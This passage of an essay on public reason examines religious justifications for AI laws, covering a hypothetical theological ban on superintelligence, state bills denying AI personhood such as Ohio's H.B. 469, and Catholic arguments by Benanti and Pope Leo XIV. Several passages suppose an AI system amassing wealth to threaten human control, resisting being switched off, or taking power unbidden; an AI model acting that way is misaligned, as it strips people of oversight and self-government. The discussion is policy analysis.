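The clergy announced an appeal, according to Americans United's *Missouri clergy will appeal ruling upholding state’s near-total abortion ban* (2024). Americans United's *Missouri Abortion Ban Lawsuit* now lists the case as closed. In November 2024 Missouri's voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution, which affected the ban more than the lawsuit had. The legislature then put a repeal of that right on the November 2026 ballot. Neither measure addressed whether a statute may cite God as a reason.

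### A technology ban with a theological preamble

Suppose a legislature bans superintelligence, sets a penalty of 20 years in prison, and opens the statute with the words "God alone is the author of minds". Such a law has no precedent, so we can only infer from the cases above how each court would judge it.

An American court would probably uphold the ban. The engineer's lawyer would quote the preamble and cite *Edwards*. The government would reply that the preamble regulates nobody, as in *Webster*, and that a ban on a dangerous technology merely coincides with some people's theology, as in *Harris*. It would add that the statute doesn't make anyone pray. If the legislators had also heard evidence about loss of control, this defence should succeed fairly easily. If they had discussed only religious reasons, the engineer would have had a good chance before 2022. Her chance now depends on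 whether judges still require a secular purpose, and the present Supreme Court seems unlikely to. She might do better under a state constitution, though the Missouri clergy who tried this lost.

The European Court of Human Rights would first ask which of the engineer's rights the ban affects. Parrillo had also claimed that freedom of expression covers scientific research, but the court declared that complaint inadmissible. A company could argue that the ban interferes with its property by making its chips and software useless, but the Convention lets states control the use of property in the general interest. The judges would probably see a disputed moral question with no European consensus and give the government wide discretion. A 20-year sentence might trouble them because it is more than three times the Italian maximum, but the preamble probably wouldn't if the parliamentary record showed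 a real debate.

The engineer's best hope would be the Inter-American Court, unless she were American, because the United States has never ratified the Convention. The judges would weigh the harm to her against the good the ban does. Being forbidden to build a machine is a smaller harm than being unable to have a child, and if the government showed a serious danger to human life, she would probably lose. If the government offered only the claim about God and minds, the judges would have little to weigh against the harm to her. They refused to rely on contested metaphysics to define "conception" in a treaty, and they would probably be at least as reluctant to accept it as grounds for a prison sentence.

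In any of these courts, a government lawyer could try to save the ban with an argument the legislators never made. Judges who apply the lenient American test generally accept any legitimate purpose they can imagine for a law, even one no legislator had in mind. The European judges found an aim for Italy when its lawyers had not named one. So a legislature could ban superintelligence purely to please God, and its lawyers could defend the ban entirely on safety grounds. Rawls would still say the legislators had wronged the engineer, because they were obliged to believe in the public reasons when they voted.

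## American state laws that deny personhood to AI

One American legislator has already defended an AI bill by citing a theological doctrine, though no technology ban yet has a theological preamble. In September 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 469, which would declare all AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that when someone asked him how he could be confident that AI would never develop inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings bear God's image. Alabama's chief justice cited the same doctrine in the frozen embryo case.

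Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws, and some also gave religious reasons. These laws are much milder than a ban on superintelligence, because they restrict the legal status an AI system can have but don't forbid anyone to build one.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, for example by owning property or signing contracts. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two main theories. Under the dominant theory, almost anything becomes a legal person if the law gives it rights or duties, which is why corporations, ships and cities qualify. The rival "bundle" theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and liabilities, which lawyers can examine one by one.

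Legal personhood doesn't depend on consciousness. Corporations are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and dogs aren't, despite being able to feel. Moral status is separate from legal personhood. If an AI system could suffer, its suffering might matter for its own sake, and a legislature could protect it with an anti-cruelty law without making it a legal person.

No court has yet recognised an AI system as a legal person, so the state laws take away nothing that AI systems now have. (In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never published any documents, and this was probably a publicity stunt.) The AI Frontiers essay *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood themselves.

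### Inside House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whether or not people call it superintelligence. The bill would declare every such system nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from treating one as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

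An AI system couldn't marry a human or another AI system, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. It also couldn't own property, including bank accounts and copyrights. Anything it generated would belong to whoever was responsible for the system. The television host Stephen Colbert made fun of the marriage rule. Claggett responded by showing a reporter a post about a Japanese woman who had just married her AI boyfriend.

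The bill also assigns liability for harm caused by AI. The AI system itself can't be liable. Its owner or user is responsible, and a developer may also be liable if a design defect caused the harm. A parent company would be liable only in special cases, for instance if it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to escape damages. Missouri's version, *HB 1746*, lists the same cases, but as grounds on which a court *may* hold the parent liable.

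H.B. 469 has drafting problems. It counts anyone who "creates" an AI system as its owner, so a company that builds and runs a chatbot is both an owner, responsible for all harm, and a developer, responsible only for defects. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that the bill also defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

An Ohio company could still train a superintelligence under this bill, though it would have to give priority to safety, supervise the system and report serious accidents. The engineer who faces 20 years in prison under the imagined ban would have committed no crime under the bill.

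### From orangutans to chatbots

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, and AI was a minor part of the case for it. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told her colleagues about an orangutan that had supposedly gained personhood abroad and kept it when it moved to Florida, and about a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to get workers' rights. She admitted that nobody was campaigning for such things in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She also said the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because it worried about rights for farm animals.

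Opposition to rights for nature was just as important in Utah, which passed its law in 2024. Some residents wanted personhood for the Great Salt Lake, and the law's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists used personhood as a weapon. The law bars government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, animals, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged it, but in May 2025 a trial court dismissed the case without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list.

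Since 2025 most new bills have focused on AI. By the end of August 2026, according to an essay in AI Frontiers, legislators had introduced bills in twelve states and enacted them in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The essay calls all four laws bans on AI personhood, which is a little strong. As Liebman notes, North Dakota's 2023 law only defines the word "person" for the state's statutes. Its first draft would have denied personhood to corporations too. Tennessee's measure, which became law in April 2026, also takes the form of a definition.

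Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2 and its Senate 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill denying AI personhood in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his ideas. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* showed Claggett's bill still in committee in April 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the session ends in December.

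### The sponsors' reasons

Most sponsors gave more than one reason. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) quotes Claggett as saying that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". He told Evans, a reporter, that humans differ fundamentally from any synthetic intelligence because they bear God's image, and that a donkey that could speak still wouldn't be human. He also wanted judges to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

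Maynard raised the same two concerns, religion and liability, in Oklahoma. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), he connects his bill to the principle that people's rights come from their Creator, and says man-made machines must never have the status of the people they serve. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, his reason is that companies shouldn't be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI".

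The two sponsors of Tennessee's bill gave different reasons for it. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Pody, who wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Representative Michele Reneau cited chatbots on ballots, AI chief executives and suicides among people who had become attached to chatbots.

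Nichols gave a religious reason after her bill had passed. She told the law professor Sital Kalantry (2025), for *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, that AI personhood would undermine natural rights, which she said are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". There is less evidence that Brooks had a religious reason. Liebman notes that Brooks named the Bible when a survey asked which book explains his political philosophy, and takes this as a sign that theology shaped his view of personhood. That may be right, but many American politicians would give the same answer. On the House floor, Brooks made the circular but secular argument that "a person is a person, and a tree is not".

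### What imago dei can support

Claggett's remarks suggest an argument along these lines:

1. God made human beings, and nothing else, in his image.
2. Human beings are moral agents because they bear that image.
3. An AI system doesn't bear it, so it can never be a moral agent, however capable it becomes.
4. Only moral agents can answer for their actions in court, so the law should never treat an AI system as a person.

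An unbeliever has no reason to accept the first step. A believer should also doubt the fourth, because courts hold corporations responsible every day even though corporations don't bear God's image. Imago dei may explain why human beings have a special worth, but it can't explain who counts as a person in a lawsuit. Michelle Stennett, an Idaho state senator, asked Nichols how she could deny personhood to other nonhuman things while corporations kept it, and Nichols answered only that her bill wouldn't affect corporations.

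The argument also does not support the declaration about consciousness. A Christian can believe both that only humans bear God's image and that animals feel pain. Claggett was probably thinking of Balaam's donkey, in the Book of Numbers, which complains aloud about being beaten. So even people who share his doctrine need another reason to think that AI will never be conscious.

### Testing the provisions separately

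The liability rules have a public rationale. A person injured by an AI system needs somebody to sue, and a company shouldn't escape liability by blaming its software. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the Ohio bill for this reason. Kalantry also argues against AI personhood without relying on theology. If an AI system were a separate legal person, she argues, the company behind it could leave it with too little money to pay its victims.

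Others think personhood could make AI *more* accountable. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that an advanced AI system with its own property and contracts would have something to lose, so a court could enforce the law against it. Nobody knows whether that would work. But both sides are arguing about how to prevent harm and compensate victims, and citizens can assess their evidence whatever they believe about God.

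A state can hold companies responsible for their AI without deciding whether AI is conscious, though. Kalantry describes a California law that does this by barring defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. TechNet, an industry group that opposes the Ohio bill, told legislators that existing product liability law already covers negligent design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, replied that such laws generally don't cover software, so there may be a gap in the law.

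The rules on property and company office also have public reasons. An AI system that could own assets and run companies might gather enough wealth to threaten human control, although a powerful enough system might threaten it without legal rights. On marriage, the Alliance for Secure AI points out that a spouse can make medical and financial decisions. Few people would want a company's product to make those decisions for its customers. AI Frontiers opposes the broader bills but suggests that a law limited to AI marriage would address this concern.

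Child safety is also a public reason, but it does little to justify these laws, because a lonely teenager can become just as attached to a chatbot that isn't a legal person. Maynard seems to have understood this, since he filed a separate bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. Concern for children is therefore not the sufficient reason that Rawls's proviso requires.

Claggett described his declaration that AI isn't conscious as an attempt to define what will always be nonsentient, and he based it on a religious doctrine. One could also read it as a legal convention, though he didn't defend it that way. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for tariff purposes without contradicting their botanical classification as fruit.

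Scientists disagree about whether AI could become conscious. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost thinks no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But the Ohio bill also covers future systems, including designs nobody has thought of yet. If one of them could suffer, the declaration would direct Ohio's officials to ignore its suffering. As with the embryo, legislators need some view of what AI is, and imago dei isn't one that all reasonable citizens could accept.

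### Does a sponsor's motive taint the law?

On Rawls's account, a sponsor's religious motive doesn't count against a law that also has sufficient political reasons. Besides, the 94 people who voted for Oklahoma's measure can't all have had the same reason.

In Tennessee, Pody wanted the state to "clearly define what life actually is", and the original bill defined "life", "human being" and "natural person". The summary of the enacted law mentions only that "person" excludes AI and machines, so the part closest to Pody's theology seems to have been dropped. A legislator could support the remaining rule simply because she didn't want companies to escape responsibility by blaming their chatbots. She would wrong nobody by voting for it alongside a colleague whose reasons were religious.

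A similar rule may soon come from the other party. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's legislature, is introducing a bill to confirm that AI isn't a person or a shield from criminal liability. If a sponsor's motive could make a law illegitimate, the same wording might be legitimate in Kentucky but not in Oklahoma, which is hard to believe. American courts probably wouldn't strike it down in either state, since they allow laws that coincide with religious teaching.

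Motive still matters because it can explain why a bill goes further than its public reasons justify. Claggett's concern about companies using machines to avoid responsibility supports his liability rules and perhaps the bar on personhood, but not a permanent declaration about consciousness. A legislator who agrees with him about liability should ask for another reason before voting for that clause.

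### Review clauses and bright lines

None of the bills Rost examined has a sunset clause or provides for scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have denied personhood for ten years, after which the law would expire unless legislators renewed it. At a minimum, he thinks legislators should have to reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience, and he thinks AI needs something similar.

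A future legislature could repeal any of these laws even without a sunset clause, but someone would first have to advocate for AI systems. As with cloning, a review makes sense only if new evidence could undermine the reason for the law, and no discovery could show that a computer bears God's image. The liability rules don't need an expiry date either way, since companies still shouldn't be able to blame their software in 2036.

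The best defence of a bright line against AI personhood is *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026), a paper for the Institute for Family Studies. John Ehrett, a lawyer and former Senate aide, thinks early American ideas of natural rights depended on God as the author of nature, but his main objections to AI personhood are about its consequences. He expects it to protect AI companies from lawsuits and increase their power. An AI "person" would run on its developer's hardware, so the developer would become its guardian and could lobby in its name. Ehrett also fears that legal personhood for AI would make relationships with machines seem normal and weaken those between humans.

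His most interesting argument is about disability. If AI systems earn personhood through intelligence, he argues, people will start to see personhood as a matter of degree, and humans with intellectual disabilities will seem to have less of it. That is a serious worry about any test based on intelligence, but it has less force if the test is the capacity to suffer, which doesn't depend on intelligence.

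Ehrett's point about power is also a reason to hesitate over sunset clauses. Companies could one day have a large financial stake in AI personhood, and they could time their lobbying to a law's expiry date. A supporter of a permanent rule can therefore have a public reason for it, though that reason applies to personhood and not to claims about consciousness.

One can firmly oppose legal personhood for AI without deciding whether AI could be conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for frontier AI would be "both unjustified and disastrous", but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because these systems operate in swarms.

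Ehrett thinks Claggett's bill weakens the case against AI personhood. Declaring that AI isn't conscious and can't marry implies that these were real possibilities, he argues, since nobody passes laws to clarify that hammers aren't persons. He advises legislators to avoid such language and treat AI as a product. Ohio could follow that advice by keeping the bill's liability rules and deleting the declaration that AI isn't conscious, the clause Claggett defended by appealing to imago dei.

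## Catholic arguments about superintelligence, premise by premise

Claggett went straight from imago dei to a clause in a bill. Catholic writers on AI tend to argue at greater length, and many steps in their arguments don't rely on claims about God. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, has written an essay about superintelligence. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, about AI in general.

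Both men mix three sorts of premise. A theological premise depends on God, scripture or church authority. A philosophical premise does not depend on God, but it belongs to a contested view of minds or the good life. A public premise rests on political values, such as safety and liberty, and on evidence others can inspect. Rawls would let a fundamental law rest only on public premises.

### From the divine spark to public consent

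Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is more than calculation. People can be wise, tell right from wrong and care about what is true or beautiful, and they owe these abilities to the soul, which Benanti calls the "divine spark".
2. An algorithm can't have a soul, however well it imitates intelligence.
3. Rights belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection, so AI must remain a tool and never become a master.
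4. It is morally unacceptable to build systems that nobody can control, or to hand them too many critical decisions.
5. Therefore nobody should develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight. That requires a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and clear public consent.

The premises about the soul are theological. Benanti supports them with the secular claim that subjective experience is "likely not a Turing-computable problem", meaning that a computer probably couldn't produce it just by following rules. That may be right, but a likelihood can't justify his claim that AI must *never* have rights.

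Benanti's premise about rights is philosophical, but as he words it, it excludes too many people. A newborn has no duties and doesn't reflect on morality, yet the Catholic Church firmly holds that newborns have rights. Benanti could reply, like Finnis, that a newborn has the underlying capacity for both and will use it later. But then he would need to explain why no machine could ever have that capacity, and his main answer in the essay is that machines have no soul.

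The last two steps are public, and they don't need the others. Someone who thinks souls are a superstition can still want proof of safety before a company builds something it might not be able to control. The premises about the soul, for their part, do nothing to support Benanti's two conditions. No scientific consensus could give a machine a soul, and if building one wronged God, a referendum wouldn't put that right. His conclusion is therefore a conditional ban, with much the same conditions as a joint statement he signed. (A company might read "sufficient oversight" as asking only for regulation.)

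Starting with the soul may also lead readers to infer wrongly that a machine without one can't outwit them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years without wisdom or an orientation toward beauty. Benanti avoids this mistake, since he warns about uncontrollable systems, but nothing he writes about the spark explains why such systems would be dangerous.

### What the encyclical asks for

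According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed the encyclical, whose title means "Magnificent Humanity", on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. In its 82 pages, Leo XIV doesn't discuss superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), and he doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence.

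This disappointed people who worry about losing control of AI. Transformer, the newsletter that published Benanti's essay, complains in *What the Pope got wrong* that Leo ignores the catastrophic risks that leading scientists have described. It adds that the Vatican had discussed these risks in January 2025, in the document *Antiqua et Nova*. The mathematician Haggstrom makes a similar complaint about the risk of human extinction in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, though he welcomes Leo as an ally against the big technology companies.

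Leo does ask for regulation, and PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* presents the encyclical mainly as a call for it. He also opposes letting AI make lethal decisions. The passage closest to a ban (paragraphs 106 and 107) is about slowing down, but people can slow a project down and still intend to finish it. His call to "disarm" AI in paragraph 110 is less drastic than it sounds. The Immanent Frame explains it as giving up the mentality of domination in the contest for geopolitical or commercial power.

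Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Pope Leo was talking about a pause long before the alarm of September 2026. That month he told reporters that worries about AI going rogue were not "fake news" (ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026). In a speech on 30 October, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Report from the Vatican*, he said that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI, and cited paragraphs 97 and 104 of the encyclical. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

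That comparison comes close to an argument against superintelligence, and it is entirely public. But Leo said which kind of system is better without asking governments to prohibit the other kind. He does ask for bans when he wants them; *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he urged governments meeting in Geneva to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

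### Sorting Leo's premises

The clearest theological material is in paragraphs 7 to 10, where Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their languages. Nehemiah, a Jewish governor under the Persian king, leads the people of Jerusalem in rebuilding the city's ruined walls. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* quotes Leo's description of the better kind of project, which has "God at the center" and restores relationships before stones. An unbeliever can learn something from both stories but has no reason to put God at the centre of anything.

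Leo's account of how AI differs from human intelligence (paragraph 99) is partly philosophical, and so is his qualified criticism of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits (115–117). An atheist could share his view that people live better if they accept their limits, but Rawls would still exclude it from lawmaking because it is a view about the best way to live.

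Other premises are public or nearly so. Leo criticizes a race for "geopolitical or commercial dominance" and the power of a few private companies to decide AI's future for everybody. He also relies on standard principles of Catholic social teaching. Many secular federalists accept one of these, subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies shouldn't take over decisions that smaller ones can make well. Another is the universal destination of goods, the principle that God meant the earth's resources for everyone. An unbeliever can agree that these resources should be shared without accepting that God intended it.

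Leo discusses the Church's role in politics in paragraphs 18 to 27. Pope Benedict XVI wrote in 2005 that the Church argues from reason and natural law in its social teaching, and that it must not replace the state. Catholics who look for arguments that unbelievers could accept are therefore following their own tradition rather than simply giving in to liberal philosophers.

Neither Benanti nor Leo argues for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The best way to find out whether their theology could support one is to imagine a believer who thinks it does, and who offers four religious arguments for making the ban law. A good secular translation of each argument would keep its conclusion and strength, rely on no hidden theology, and be able to persuade an unbeliever.

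### The soul as consciousness or responsibility

The believer's first argument is that only God gives souls, so nobody may try to make a mind. The obvious way to make this argument secular is to replace the soul with consciousness. The argument would then be that machines can't have experiences, so people shouldn't build machines to think for them.

The premise doesn't depend on theology. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980, without mentioning God, that running a program is never enough for understanding. An unbeliever could accept his argument, although many philosophers don't. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a superintelligence without experiences might still be very useful or very dangerous.

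Consciousness makes a better argument for a ban if machines *could* have it. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that governments ban research until 2050 if it aims at or risks creating artificial consciousness, because it might create an enormous amount of suffering. His argument depends on the possibility of conscious machines, which Benanti thinks unlikely. It would also support only a conditional ban, since scientists might one day learn to build a superintelligence that certainly doesn't suffer.

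An argument from responsibility is a better secular translation. When a judge sends someone to prison, the prisoner can demand reasons, appeal, and campaign to have the judge removed. A machine can't be ashamed of a mistake, and punishing it would mean nothing to the person it harmed. Leo makes this kind of argument in his October speech, where he calls for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The argument has no hidden theological premise, and unbelievers already accept it in other settings, as when they want a named surgeon to answer for an operation.

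This translation is as strong as the original, because people will always need somebody to hold responsible. But it changes the conclusion from a ban on making a mind to a rule about who makes decisions. Under that rule, a hospital could use a superintelligence for advice as long as doctors made the decisions.

Doctors can oversee an AI system only as long as they can tell its good advice from bad. If a system outperforms all of them at nearly everything, a doctor who "oversees" it may just be signing whatever it recommends, which is neither informed nor effective oversight. So the argument supports regulation for most AI and a conditional ban on systems whose decisions nobody can meaningfully check. Better methods for explaining and testing those decisions would weaken the case for the ban.

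### The image of God as equal dignity

The second argument is that God made only human beings in his image, so nobody may make a rival to them. Its usual secular translation is that every person has equal dignity, a worth that doesn't depend on talent, usefulness or intelligence.

Equal dignity supports several rules about AI. Benanti wants to stop governments from using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, because people aren't data points to "be managed, scored, or discarded". These rules can be permanent for the same reason the ban on slavery can be. Better technology wouldn't make it acceptable to rank citizens by their worth. Unbelievers can accept the rules too, and many already do.

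But the translation leaves out the idea that superintelligence would be a rival. If a person's worth doesn't depend on her intelligence, a more intelligent machine can't reduce that worth. A child with a severe intellectual disability lives among people far cleverer than she is, and she is their equal. It would be odd to tell her parents that their dignity is in danger because something has become cleverer than them. If anything, people who believe in equal dignity have reason to be calmer about superintelligence than people who base human worth on intelligence.

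The translation also loses the word "only", because the equal worth of all human beings doesn't imply that nothing else has worth. To keep it, the believer has to add a premise about what machines lack, and he will probably appeal to the soul again. Equal dignity on its own supports permanent regulation of how people use AI on one another. It would support a ban on *building* superintelligence only through an argument about power, that such a system would be likely to put some people, or everyone, in a subordinate position.

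### Babel as unaccountable power

Leo uses the story of Babel to make an argument about power. The believer says that God forbids human beings to storm heaven with their own technology. Stated without religious premises, the argument is that a few companies are building something that could give them power over everybody else, and nobody can hold them to account.

This translation passes two of the checks more easily than the other translations do. It has no hidden theology, and unbelievers across the political spectrum already worry about concentrated power. It also has some support in how people have read the story. The first-century historian Josephus blamed the tower on Nimrod, a ruler who was turning his government into a tyranny.

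The Babel story in Genesis has no tyrant, though. Everyone on earth speaks one language and agrees to build, and God still objects. The translated version is a complaint about unaccountable power, so most of the objection would disappear if voters in every country approved a superintelligence and an elected body controlled it. The believer would still think that humanity was trying to reach heaven.

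So the translation weakens the conclusion. Overly concentrated power is a reason for antitrust law, licensing, public audits and international institutions. Leo seems to accept this. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he thinks the most urgent task is to identify international institutions that will put ethical principles for AI into practice.

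Leo's choice of Nehemiah also suggests that he doesn't object to ambitious building in itself. In the biblical account, families repair the stretches of wall nearest their own homes, and during the work Nehemiah makes the rich return fields they have taken from the poor. Together, Leo's two stories support shared and fair control of a technology more than they support a ban.

Someone could still use the story of Babel to argue for a conditional ban. If the first group to build a superintelligence would gain so much power that no institution could restrain it afterwards, the institutions must be in place before anyone builds one. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that its supporters would need to defend with evidence.

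### Idolatry as the surrender of self-government

The last argument is that God forbids people to worship things they have made. Part of the biblical objection to idols is that they are useless. They have mouths but can't speak, and people who trust them become like them. Benanti's fear of a "new, lifeless authority" rests on the same idea, which he can state without appealing to the commandment.

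Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made the political version of this argument. In *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office, he says that human beings are "creatures—not gods", and that because there is only one God, Americans allow "no man or class of men to rule over us". A secular version would be that free and equal citizens shouldn't hand their political decisions to a machine they can't question or remove.

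Hawley's version depends little on theology. For centuries kings agreed that there was only one God, and claimed that he had appointed them. Getting from one God to self-government requires a further belief in political equality, and that belief supports self-government without monotheism. Rawls counted an equal share in political power among the public values, so an unbeliever can accept the translated argument on the same terms as anyone else.

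It is also the only one of the four translations that still holds if the machine is both safe and kind. Under a superintelligence that governed wisely, harmed nobody and couldn't be switched off, people might live longer and more comfortably, but they would no longer govern themselves. John Stuart Mill thought the law shouldn't let a person sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the right to give it up permanently. Likewise, a majority of today's citizens has no right to give away the votes of everyone born after them.

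This supports a *permanent* rule against giving an AI system political authority that citizens can't take back, but not yet a ban on building superintelligence. The biblical commandment forbids making an idol as well as bowing to it, whereas citizens give up no authority when an engineer builds a system they can still overrule. The argument applies to the engineer only if her system could take power without being given it. In that case, building it amounts to surrendering self-government, and the state may stop her until someone can rule out that possibility.

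Of the four, this comes closest to what the believer wants. If he could show that *any* system more capable than all human beings would eventually rule them, he would have a public argument for a permanent ban. Few people would call that claim absurd, but nobody has proved it. A company might find a reliable way to keep such a system under human authority, and then the argument would justify only the rule about authority.

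### Whose ethics go into the machine?

In paragraph 107, Leo asks that the ethical frameworks companies build into AI systems be open to discussion and to shared standards. Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, answer carefully on disputed subjects, and follow principles that their employees have written. Users may therefore get a little moral instruction from a software company every day, including users who would never knowingly accept it.

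Rawls's criterion of reciprocity addresses the same worry about terms that other people couldn't reasonably accept. The criterion also limits what a pope can ask for. If the frameworks have to meet shared standards, as Leo asks, Catholics can't demand that a general-purpose chatbot treat Catholic doctrine as true, any more than an atheist engineer may train it to treat religion as a delusion.

Public reason, however, doesn't bind private associations. A church can run a Catholic chatbot, and a company can sell one with a strong personality, without violating any duty of civility. Leo's demand makes most sense for the few systems that very large numbers of people rely on, or for any system a government uses to make decisions about citizens.

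The other difference is that principles can be open to discussion without being acceptable. A company could publish its principles, invite comments for a month and change nothing. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for "informed critics" of the AI laboratories at the encyclical's launch. Critics are useful, but they can only complain, whereas citizens who dislike a law can vote out the people who passed it. To meet Rawls's standard, somebody would have to check whether people of different religions could reasonably accept the principles.

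Paragraph 107 also makes it harder to read the encyclical as an argument for a ban. Leo asks how people should choose the values that go into AI, which matters only if they keep building it.

### The image of God in a senator's mouth

Benanti was writing in a newsletter, which belongs to Rawls's background culture. Leo is a head of state, but he holds no office in the democracies he was addressing. Both may use theology freely. Hawley can vote on federal law, so Rawls would hold him to a higher standard.

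Hawley (2026), in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, gives mostly public reasons. He begins with Festus, Missouri, where the city council approved a $6 billion data centre over residents' objections and voters then removed every incumbent on the ballot. He argues that data centre companies should pay for their own power and protect local water, and that government should help people who lose their jobs. He also describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Hawley's GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026.

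The article also draws a good deal on religion. Hawley writes that Americans are "all made in the image of God", and that a country with "our heritage of faith" has always judged its laws by the dignity of the individual, the sanctity of labour and the priority of the poor. He puts one religious idea in secular terms as well, describing work as a calling, the Puritans' term, and adding that this is an empirical observation as well as a theological truth.

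Hawley's case for the GUARD Act easily satisfies Rawls's proviso. He argues in the same article that the act would protect children from sexual approaches and suicide, which is a sufficient reason without any theology. His appeal to the heritage of faith is weaker, because even if the country's laws have Christian origins, that doesn't give a Hindu or an atheist a reason to accept them. His word "always" is also hard to reconcile with slavery, which Americans kept legal for generations although many of them were religious.

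Habermas would treat Hawley's article more leniently than Rawls would, because a piece in The Free Press seems to belong to the informal public sphere even if a senator wrote it. But if Hawley read its closing paragraph into the Senate record, Habermas would want it struck out, while Rawls would allow it alongside the public reasons.

Hawley calls AI a tool that people can use for good or ill, and he doesn't ask for a ban. If he did propose a permanent ban on superintelligence because people are creatures and not gods, his points about children and electricity bills would not justify it, since those problems call for regulation. He would need an argument about self-government strong enough to justify the prison sentences without the theology.

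Hawley might also disagree with Benanti about the conditions for developing superintelligence. He writes that "a country governed by experts is not a republic", whereas Benanti wants scientists to agree before anyone goes ahead. Benanti's second condition, public consent, would answer part of Hawley's complaint, because scientists could delay superintelligence by disagreeing but couldn't approve it on the public's behalf.

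### What a believer could say against all this

A devout reader may find these translations beside the point, because his objection is that Babel's builders offended God, not that they governed it badly. If people built a superintelligence that was safe, shared and easy to overrule, the translated arguments would no longer apply, but he would still think building it was a sin. Engels, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, makes a related complaint about Leo, whose encyclical he considers brave but only "almost" a refusal. In his view, the Church shied away from the question that matters most.

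The believer is right that restating his objection as a worry about unaccountable power leaves out the sin, which to him was the whole objection. But he wants the state to enforce his objection as well as other people to understand it. He can make himself understood in religious terms, from a pulpit or in a newspaper. Enforcement means threatening the engineer with prison, and she does not accept an offence against God as a reason for that.

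Some Catholics would add that the loss is smaller than it looks. The natural law tradition holds that God's commands about justice are also good for human beings. If so, people should usually be able to discover reasons for a true prohibition without revelation. A believer who finds no such reasons for a permanent ban might keep looking or wonder whether God forbids something narrower.

### Does "dignity" smuggle the theology back in?

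Secular critics have the opposite worry, that the translation hasn't removed enough. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who disliked Meilaender's talk of children as gifts, argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept. She thought it meant either respect for people and their autonomy, which those words express more clearly, or nothing definite. The psychologist Steven Pinker suspected in 2008 that conservative members of the President's Council on Bioethics were using dignity to bring religious morality into policy.

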